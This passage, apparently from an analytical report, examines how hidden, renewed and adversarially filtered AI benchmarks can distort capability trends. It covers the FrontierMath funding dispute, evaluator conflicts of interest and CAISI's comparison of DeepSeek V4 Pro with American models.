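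Scores alone reveal something about a hidden test set. Suppose a team makes 100 versions of a program, each able to solve 20% of tasks, and tests them all on the same 120 hidden tasks. If luck affects each version separately, the best one will score about 29%. That score overstates the version's ability by almost half, even though the team hasn't seen a single task. On a second hidden set, the same version would probably score about 20%.

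The rules in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) guard against this. During the contest, a live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set, and the organisers reported results on the private set only once, after entries had closed. The foundation also warns commercial providers not to use its tests as a development tool.

### Why secrecy doesn't stop targeting

Benchmark makers usually publish example tasks, so a developer can practise for a test even if its questions are hidden. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This broke no rule, since the puzzles exist for practice. But the foundation hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had raised the score.

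A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. It trained a model with only four billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then trained it again during the test. The team didn't need to see the hidden tasks for either round of training.

A high score on a hidden test set shows that a model can solve new items of a familiar kind. Training newer models on more items of that kind can still inflate a trend, as it did with multiple-choice questions.

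The ARC Prize Foundation tries to limit targeting of its benchmark by requiring commercial model services on its verified leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month. It expects companies with that many customers to face pressure to build models that work well in general. This probably keeps out models built only for puzzles, but a large company can still add some puzzles to its training data.

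### What outsiders can't check

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and released the corrected version 19 months later. Outsiders couldn't have found most of the errors, because they could read only the few public problems and the logs of models' attempts at those. One of the public problems was also misstated. Epoch AI fixed it in January 2026 and noted that several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

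Outsiders found faults in SWE-bench Pro's public set much sooner. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, changed the official test files so that agents couldn't read the correct fix in a project's change history. OpenAI's audit also covered only the public set. The hidden tasks may well have similar faults, since Scale AI checked them by the same methods, but outsiders can't count those faults.

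Only the owner of a private benchmark, or someone with the owner's permission, can repeat a run that went wrong. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and most such failures counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one solved problem. If the benchmark had been public, anyone with an xAI account could have rerun those eight problems.

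Private benchmarks also tend to cover few models. The ARC Prize Foundation caps each run at $10,000, doesn't average over repeated runs and turns down many requests. It does this partly to save money and staff time, but also to limit how many companies receive the hidden tasks. With fewer models tested, a capability index has fewer results linking the private benchmark to others.

The rule against storing questions can exclude even a leading model. In June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, and that the foundation put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%.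 A trend line drawn only through the records would show one 22-point jump, although there were probably two smaller steps.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, the press said AI companies couldn't train on its unpublished problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and claimed it scored 25% on FrontierMath. That same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which was the first public sign that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark.

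The LessWrong post objected that many contributors did not know about OpenAI's role. Their non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He said it was a mistake not to have negotiated harder. He wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. He also argued that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. OpenAI staff denied training on FrontierMath or using it to guide o3's development.

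Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It was also finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI conceded that the contract had never barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

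The hidden solutions could have provided an independent check on o3's score, but the set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the model. Besiroglu's reply described the set as if it already existed. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch couldn't vouch for the 25% until it had run its own test. He personally believed the score was legitimate.

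Some critics worried less about training on the problems than about repeated testing. With access to the problems, OpenAI could run FrontierMath on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. A promise not to train on them wouldn't necessarily rule that out. One contributor added that even a written promise would be hard to check.

Later results provide some evidence about whether access helped. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't, which Epoch AI described as no evidence of overfitting. GPT-5.4 Pro showed a similar pattern on Tier 4, but on Tiers 1–3 Epoch AI found that it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. This 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so access might have added nothing or as much as 25 points.

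The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. If the hidden Tier 4 problems are easier, that could mask an advantage on the ones OpenAI had seen. Splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models in the same way would be a better check. If OpenAI's models gained no more than theirs on the problems OpenAI could see, compared with the hidden ones, access probably hadn't helped much.

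Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models also differed from OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, compared with Epoch AI's 290.

High costs make this kind of funding attractive. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI still takes money from AI companies, but on more open terms. It discloses that xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation, without a secrecy agreement, and that xAI had no say over publication. Epoch AI also offers paid access to the answer-checking programs for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of unsolved mathematics problems, and commits to treating all buyers alike.

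### Evaluators that sell training data

FrontierMath's owner also had its own models tested on it. A related conflict arises when an evaluator sells training data to the companies it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which ran a private leaderboard while listing OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Such a company has an incentive to choose tests that suit its clients' models. Bansal and Maini did not find that this incentive had affected Scale AI's rankings.

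Bansal and Maini argue that bias could arise even if everyone acts in good faith. If the same experts write training examples and later judge models' answers, they may prefer models that have learned their style. To test this, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the experts of two competing companies, and each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers and had both "experts" compare the copies' answers to about 800 new questions.

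| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The two copies were 7 points apart on the Elo scale used for chatbot rankings when GPT-4o was the judge, and 81 points apart when Claude was. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude and suggest that the two judges may differ in how much they favour their own style. But both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so they can't show which judge is more biased. Perhaps the Claude-trained copy was better and GPT-4o underrated it.

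The experiment shows that the choice of judge can change a result considerably, though it used language models in place of people. Benchmarks that a program can score, such as FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, mostly avoid this kind of bias, but their owners still choose which tasks to include and which models to test. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators declare their financial ties and that companies keep the staff who train models apart from those who evaluate them, much as banks separate divisions with conflicting interests.

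### Making private results checkable

An evaluator can commit to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI reports doing this for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which included PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark. Readers can't verify the timing unless the evaluator published the list in advance. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the hidden items, a short code computed from the files that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. If the items became public later, anyone could recompute the hash and check that the test had not changed.

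A public sample as difficult as the hidden test lets outsiders see what the hidden tasks are like and helps the owner check for overfitting. ARC-AGI-2 has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, and eWeek reports that the organisers calibrated them so that scores are directly comparable. The foundation accepts an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 score only if its public and semi-private results differ by no more than three percentage points. It allows a gap of ten points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where they are harder.

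With only 120 tasks in each set, chance can produce a gap of more than three points. If a program had a 50% chance of solving each task, its two scores would differ by more than that nearly two-thirds of the time. The gap would be smaller if most tasks were either very easy or very hard for the program, but the rule could still reject legitimate entries. It could also miss a leak, because memorising a tenth of one set would raise a score of 50% by only about five points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

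Sets of about 800 tasks would be large enough to detect a five-point gap. SWE-bench Pro's public and held-out sets are roughly that size, and Deng and colleagues kept the held-out set to check for such a gap. But the two sets come from different software projects, so a small gap could also reflect a difference in difficulty.

A model that scores much higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones has probably overfitted to the public tasks. If the gap later shrinks, the hidden tasks may have leaked, and the ARC Prize Foundation watches for this sign. An analyst should therefore track the gap over several models and not treat a small one as proof that the hidden set has not leaked.

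Outside auditors can check what the public can't. Three academics review the foundation's scoring, data security and publication rules, though not every result. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in an AI company and withdraw from decisions about its models. The foundation lists its donors, who include AI companies, and gives them no access to hidden tasks. In a fuller audit, independent experts would work through a random sample of items. At FrontierMath's error rate, a sample of 30 problems would have contained about a dozen with errors.

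Encrypted evaluation could keep the questions from the model's provider. The developer and the test owner would each send encrypted files to a secure processor whose memory neither could read. The processor would prove which program it was running, then decrypt the model and the questions internally, run the test and release only the score. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, and the largest models need many such processors working together. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights are public, so CAISI had a simpler option and ran the model on rented cloud machines. Both approaches keep the questions out of the provider's logs, but neither fixes faulty answers or prevents developers from targeting the benchmark.

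Owners can also publish a benchmark's items and the models' answers once they stop testing new models on it. Outsiders could then recheck the old scores, which long trends still depend on. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good candidate now that it is saturated. But owners aren't always free to publish. Deng and colleagues can't release the startups' code for legal reasons, and Epoch AI would need OpenAI's written permission to share the 300 problems it was first commissioned to write. A benchmark maker that wants to publish eventually should secure that right in the original contract.

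## Newly built and regularly renewed benchmarks

Benchmark makers can also prevent copying by writing the items after a model's cut-off, the date on which its training data ends. This protection needs no contract with the developer, and the makers can publish the items straight after testing so that outsiders can check them. But it expires as developers train new models on newer data, and new items lack the scores from earlier models that a trend depends on.

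### What a date protects, and for how long

LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each one's release date, so testers can evaluate a model only on problems newer than its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after its August 2023 cut-off, and that GPT-4o's score fell on those released from November 2023, its official cut-off.

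A benchmark item is uncontaminated only for models whose training data ended before the item was published. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still used the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) give the training cut-offs of five well-known models. These dates can be used to work out how much of that release is still uncontaminated for each model.

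| Model | Cut-off | Months of problems after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 3 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0 of 24 |
| MiniMax-M3 | January 2026 | 0 of 24 |

A problem published in October 2024 is too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, but it could be in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A new benchmark's protection against contamination can therefore run out within months. If an analyst keeps using the same release, more of its problems could be in the training data of each new model, so contamination raises the newer scores most and makes the trend too steep.

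Testing all the models, old and new, on problems written after the newest model's training cut-off is better than choosing different problems for each model. Both approaches avoid contamination, but the second produces scores from different tests. Using the same new problems for every model works less well when the questions concern recent events or new software, because older models are then at an unfair disadvantage.

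Published training cut-offs are approximate, and a developer may fine-tune a model on later material or give it web search. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of software bugs, uses the model's release date instead, which is safer. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if any bug report in the test is older than the model's release.

### Where new items come from

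Some makers write a whole new test once. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles of earlier versions with games, and OSWorld 2.0 is the second version of a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A test like this is new to every model that exists at its launch, but later models may have trained on its items unless the makers have kept them hidden. Epoch AI includes OSWorld 2.0 in the ECI, but its list of benchmarks doesn't yet include ARC-AGI-3.

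Other benchmark makers renew their questions regularly. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of their questions each month, renewing the whole test every six months. They take material from recent mathematics contests, research abstracts, news articles and datasets, and wait a month before publishing the newest questions. Their first two updates fell short, as the first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132.

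SWE-rebench finds new tasks automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports, and simple filters reduced these to about 153,400. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program checked that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. This produced 21,336 tasks, from which the team chose 294 for the benchmark.

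This speed means less human checking. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people would consider a task's tests fair, and it agreed with the human labels 67% of the time. Always giving the more common label would have been right 56% of the time. The team acknowledges that some tasks are probably impossible to solve from the bug report alone.

Testers can also use an exam or contest as soon as it has taken place, before solutions appear online. First Proof does this with new batches of research mathematics problems. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included contest problems from 2024 and 2025, which the model could have seen in training unless its training data ended before those contests.

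Forecasting questions offer the strongest protection, since nobody knows the answer when the model makes its prediction, but testers have to wait for the event. ForecastBench, which Zhang and Stadie used, collects such questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

### Why similar older problems weaken the protection

A new item can require exactly the same method as an old one. In one LiveBench task, the model has to correct spelling mistakes that a program has inserted into a recent research abstract. Using recent abstracts protects against copying, but a developer can still target the task by training a model on any number of similar exercises made from older abstracts.

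*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) criticises LiveCodeBench for using many LeetCode problems that test quick coding or knowledge of standard functions more than deep reasoning about algorithms. A model could have practised for such problems without having seen the new ones. In the original LiveCodeBench study, scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable over time, so the drop on LeetCode problems doesn't apply to programming contests in general.

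Rewording an old problem doesn't make it new either, and it can hide evidence of contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on problems released after their training cut-offs, but this drop was no longer clear on the reworded versions. The models may have stopped recognising problems they had seen, or the rewording may have changed the problems' difficulty. An analyst should therefore date a reworded problem by its original source, and shouldn't treat similar scores before and after the cut-off as proof that the model hadn't seen the original problems.

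### A new benchmark has no past

A new benchmark usually has scores only for current models. To link it to the rest of an index, someone has to run older models on it. Anyone who has saved an open-weight model can do this years later, but a closed model is available only while its developer offers it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixes the 130 mark on the ECI scale, is a closed model that Anthropic retired in October 2025. Outsiders can now connect a new benchmark to that part of the scale only through other models.

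Even benchmark makers who can still run old models may not want to pay to do so. White and colleagues keep 40 to 50 models on LiveBench, with about two versions from each model family. This suits readers choosing a model to use, but it leaves out many of the older models needed to measure a trend.

A new benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate if nearly every model scores close to zero. Suppose a model with an ECI of 160 scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is about 179 if its curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's and about 209 if its curve is as shallow as WeirdML's, and the 2% score is consistent with both. That 30-point range is more than two years of frontier progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

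The shape of the curve helps explain why Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. With ARC-AGI's slope, the model in the example should score 2% if the difficulty is 179, 0.2% if it is 190, and 17% if it is 168. The actual score is therefore strong evidence against a difficulty estimate that is too low, but very little evidence against one that is too high.

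Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can later make progress look too fast. If an analyst kept the difficulty fixed at 11 points too high, a new model that scored 50% would also look 11 points too capable on that benchmark, equivalent to about ten months of progress. Epoch AI instead refits all the data, so good scores from later models can correct the difficulty estimate. Until then, the estimate remains very uncertain.

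### When renewed benchmarks become harder

White and colleagues replace both the oldest and the easiest LiveBench tasks. After two updates, the models tested on every version scored about 1.2% lower on average, although the models hadn't changed. If monthly updates continued to lower scores at that rate, an unchanged model's score would fall about 7% in a year. A new model could then be considerably better than last year's and still have the same score.

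The models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between consecutive versions. But each update changed only about a tenth of the questions, so the rankings could hardly have moved much. The test's structure has also changed. LiveBench began with 18 tasks in six categories, while *Position* (2026) lists 21 datasets in seven. The overall score is an average of the category scores, so adding a category reduces the weight of the others.

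Running the same models on the old and new items shows whether the difficulty has changed. Badertdinov and colleagues did this with bugs reported in January 2025 and bugs reported in March and April 2025, and also compared the results with SWE-bench Verified. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, March–April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 31.1% | 26.7% |
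| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Across the 13 sets of results, scores rose by an average of half a point between the two periods, so the newer bugs were about as hard as the older ones. GPT-4.1's score fell 4.4 points, but judging by the percentages, each period had only about a hundred tasks, so the choice of bugs could easily account for a drop of that size.

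The automatically collected tasks in SWE-rebench may be harder or faulty, so the lower scores on it don't prove that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated. Comparing the two DeepSeek versions is more useful. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the other on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 points higher on the January bugs, but 0.6 points lower on the latest ones. A trend based only on SWE-bench Verified would therefore have shown a larger improvement than one based on the fresh bugs, though the differences on those bugs are too small to be sure of.

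Scores can fall after a model's cut-off even without contamination or harder items. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after each cut-off, so no model could have memorised the results. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier questions. The gaps disappeared when all five models answered questions from the same few months. Zhang and Stadie argue that models know more about the period around their cut-off, and that this knowledge then goes out of date.

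One recommended check for contamination is to compare the model with a second one whose training cut-off falls at a different time. Suppose a model scores 60% on problems from before its cut-off and 45% on later ones, while the second model goes from 40% to 32% on the same problems. If the change in problems affects both models equally, it probably accounts for 8 of the 15 points the first model lost, and contamination may account for the other 7. In two comparisons of this general kind on LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie found jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 points at the cut-off, which were too large to be explained by chance.

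A benchmark with fixed tasks can become harder over time if it depends on outside software. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found 28 defects, 12 of which appeared after the benchmark's release as other software changed. Repairing the tasks changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but moved none by more than three places in the ranking. An analyst could still use the old scores to rank these agents, but combining those scores with scores from the repaired version would create a false jump in the trend.

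### Tasks that current models fail

Benchmark makers often want a test with plenty of room for improvement, so they discard the tasks that current models can solve. This can make the starting score too low. Suppose a maker has 1,000 tasks, and a model has a 90% chance of solving each of the easier half and a 10% chance of solving each of the harder half. The maker runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails, about 50 easier and 450 harder ones. The model's score on the selected tasks is zero by design, but on a second attempt it would score about 18%. A different model with the same ability might do better still, because it has different weaknesses.

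In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with earlier language models. They used 18 models, one at a time, to filter four existing test sets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right.

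In one of the test sets, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the set was filtered using one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also became unstable, and scores fell most for models built from the same base model as the one used for filtering.

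Three benchmarks in the ECI, Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, were built from questions chosen to be difficult for existing models. This probably has little effect on the ECI trend, because those models were older than any in the index. It would matter more for a new benchmark whose questions were chosen to be difficult for models in the index.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that removing questions one model can answer from the options alone may not stop a stronger model from answering the remaining ones that way. Ovcharov gave models only the answer options from 11,990 multiple-choice questions in an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku got right in at least five of eight attempts.

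On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku's score fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, still without seeing the questions. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four scored well above what their preference for certain answer positions could explain, and the other 14 scored close to that level. Haiku's score is below the guessing rate, so part of its 31-point gap to GPT-5.6 must come from using Haiku as the filter. The experiment tested a shortcut, answering without the question, rather than legal knowledge, but selecting tasks by difficulty could distort comparisons in the same way.

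As with inflated scores, item response theory can correct for a filter that affects every model equally, but not for one that affects some model families more than others. Neither Phang and colleagues nor Ovcharov measured the effect on a trend over several years or on long agent tasks, so an analyst can't use their results to work out how much to subtract from a rise in scores on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3.

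Keeping only the tasks that current models fail also raises the share of faulty tasks. If 5% of 1,000 tasks are impossible because of errors and current models solve 80% of the others, keeping only the failures leaves 190 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%. Phang and colleagues found a related pattern, in which filtering kept more of the questions whose answers people disagreed about. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 87% on a corrected part of a benchmark, compared with a reported 32% on the full set. The two scores cover different sets of problems, but such a large gap suggests that errors in the tasks accounted for many of the model's failures.

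The spread of task difficulty in a new benchmark affects how fast scores later rise. If most tasks are just beyond the ability of current models, a slightly better model can solve many of them at once. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) analysed 25 popular benchmarks and found that gaps in their range of difficulty were common. Scores barely change as models improve across such a gap, then rise quickly when models reach a cluster of tasks of similar difficulty.

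A benchmark can also lose its intended difficulty quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used a group of models fixed on 24 August 2026 to select questions about Taiwan on which models would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. Some of those models were new, but the leaderboard also covered a different group of models from the one used in August, so progress may not explain the whole change. *OpenTWBench* publishes the difficulty of each question, so others can select a harder subset without writing new questions.

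### Adding a benchmark to an index

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by treating a new benchmark as a trial before relying on it.

1. Fix a numbered release of the benchmark and publish a record of any later changes. Note when the makers wrote each item and which models they used to select the tasks.
2. Run the new benchmark beside the old ones for several rounds of model releases, and give it no weight in the trend until several models score between 10% and 90%.
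3. Test at least five or six older models that cover a wide range of ability and already have scores on many other benchmarks. Use the same scaffold and token budget as for the new models, and save every answer.
4. Check the results without the models that the makers used for selection. If the benchmark's estimated difficulty changes substantially, leave those models' scores on it out of the fit.
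5. Publish the index with and without the new benchmark, so that readers can see whether an apparent acceleration comes from the changed mix.
6. Recompute the scores of all past models with the new data. Keep the old series available under its own version number, and don't attach the new scores to the end of it.

Testing older models on a new benchmark is only useful if they can solve some of the tasks. On FrontierMath Erdős, testing five more models could cost up to $102,000, and older ones would probably all score zero. In that case, it makes more sense to test each new model as it appears, until several have informative scores.

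For a renewed benchmark, the analyst should enter each batch of items separately and run at least a few of the same models on consecutive batches. The fit can then estimate how much harder or easier the new batch is. But separate entries would give the benchmark more weight with every update, so its batches together should have the weight of one benchmark.

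## Two indexes that include their makers' own benchmarks

CAISI and Anthropic both include benchmarks of their own in their indexes, and both keep some of these unpublished. In May 2026, CAISI's index put China's best model eight months behind the American frontier, although the developer's own figures suggested a gap of two months. In April 2026, Anthropic reported, based on its index, that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28.

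### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. To chart progress over time, it fitted its IRT model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and drew trend lines through each country's frontier models. In this evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

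A bad set-up probably doesn't explain the difference. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond as a check. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget, but this applies to the American models too.

Statistical noise in the index doesn't explain the difference between two months and eight either. DeepSeek scored 800, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025, the frontier gained about 200 points in six months. At that rate, DeepSeek's 28-point margin of error equals less than a month of progress. The difference comes mainly from the choice of benchmarks.

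### Is the gap larger on unpublished tests?

Two of the nine benchmarks are unpublished: the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on these two benchmarks and by only five on SWE-bench Verified. Percentage gaps near the top of a scale aren't comparable with gaps in the middle, so this difference may not mean that DeepSeek's scores on public tests are inflated. The table therefore also gives each gap in log-odds.

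| Benchmark | Items | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | 0.69 |
| PortBench | Private | 60% | 44% | 0.65 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 46% | 32% | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 79% | 74% | 0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91% | 90% | 0.12 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% | −0.10 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 95% | 96% | −0.23 |
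| SMT 2025 | Public | 94% | 96% | −0.43 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public | 92% | 97% | −1.03 |

The mathematics figures are unreliable because both models are close to the maximum. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so the five-point gap amounts to one or two of them.

CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, doesn't fit the contamination explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as public, yet DeepSeek trails on it by almost as much as on PortBench. A public benchmark can stay out of a model's training data, so this doesn't rule out contamination on other benchmarks. But DeepSeek may simply be weaker at hacking, rewriting whole programs and solving unfamiliar puzzles than at fixing small bugs. DeepSeek's technical report also left out the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek trails most, so selective reporting could have produced the same pattern.

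The difference between the PortBench and SWE-bench Verified gaps is also uncertain. CAISI's July report gives standard errors for DeepSeek's scores. If the standard errors for Opus 4.6 were similar to its successor's, the 0.37 difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate from part of the test.

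The choice of American model matters even more. The July report covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The table shows how far GLM-5.2 trailed three American models in log-odds.

| American model | Lead on SWE-bench Verified (public) | Lead on PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.04 | 1.73 |
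| GPT-5.5 | 0.34 | 1.60 |

GLM-5.2 does far better relative to GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark than on the private one, but no better relative to Opus 4.8. This may be because GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting programs, or because Claude models gain as much from exposure to SWE-bench Verified as GLM-5.2 does. OpenAI's audit found signs that American models, too, had memorised tasks. Comparing two models' public and private results therefore can't measure contamination in one unless the other is known to be uncontaminated.

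### How much depended on ARC-AGI-2?

ARC-AGI-2 carries a fifth of the weight in CAISI's list for DeepSeek because it is the only benchmark in its domain. To roughly estimate how much this mattered, one can average the scores with CAISI's weights, then leave benchmarks out and split the weight equally among the remaining domains.

| Benchmarks included | Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
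| All nine | 7.7 points |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 5.3 points |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 4.0 points |
| Without ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 0.6 points |

ARC-AGI-2 supplies 3.4 of the 7.7 points. Opus 4.6 still leads when both unpublished benchmarks are removed, but almost all of that lead comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond. On the remaining tests of science, mathematics and bug-fixing, the two models are nearly equal, as DeepSeek's own results implied. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore disagree more about which tests should count than about how DeepSeek's model performs on any given test.

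The trend chart may have given ARC-AGI-2 less weight, because it used 16 benchmarks instead of nine. CAISI's July report lists six older benchmarks that help place earlier models on the chart: Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. If the May chart added the same six, CAISI's page doesn't name its 16th benchmark. If that was a second abstract-reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2's share was 10%; otherwise it was 20%.

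### Fixing the suite in advance

A critic could object that CAISI, a US government body, chose the domains, built some of the tests and then found that Chinese models do worst on tests whose results their developers don't report. CAISI replies that it fixed its set of benchmarks beforehand.

This commitment answers the charge that CAISI picked benchmarks after seeing DeepSeek's scores. But CAISI had evaluated Chinese models before, so its staff could already have known where such models tend to be weak. The commitment also doesn't prevent the benchmarks from changing between reports. The main results table in CAISI's earlier evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking includes neither PortBench nor ARC-AGI-2. The GLM-5.2 report keeps PortBench, adds ExploitBench, and drops the abstract-reasoning domain without explanation.

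Dropping ARC-AGI-2 makes the lag harder to track over time, though it hardly suggests a bias against Chinese models, since DeepSeek had done badly on it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. Two months before GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched only GPT-5. So the Chinese frontier appears to have advanced as far in two months as the American frontier did in four.

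Scores on the eight benchmarks that both Chinese models took show a much smaller change.

| Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond only) | 32% | 39% |
| Software engineering | 59% | 59% |
| Science and knowledge | 82% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 96% | 97% |
| Average | 67% | 70% |

The unrounded averages differ by 2.2 points, and nearly all of the difference comes from hacking. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A drop of that size would remove most or all of GLM-5.2's lead. The apparent catching up may therefore be partly due to the new set of benchmarks and the prompt. Refitting both models on one fixed set of benchmarks would show how much.

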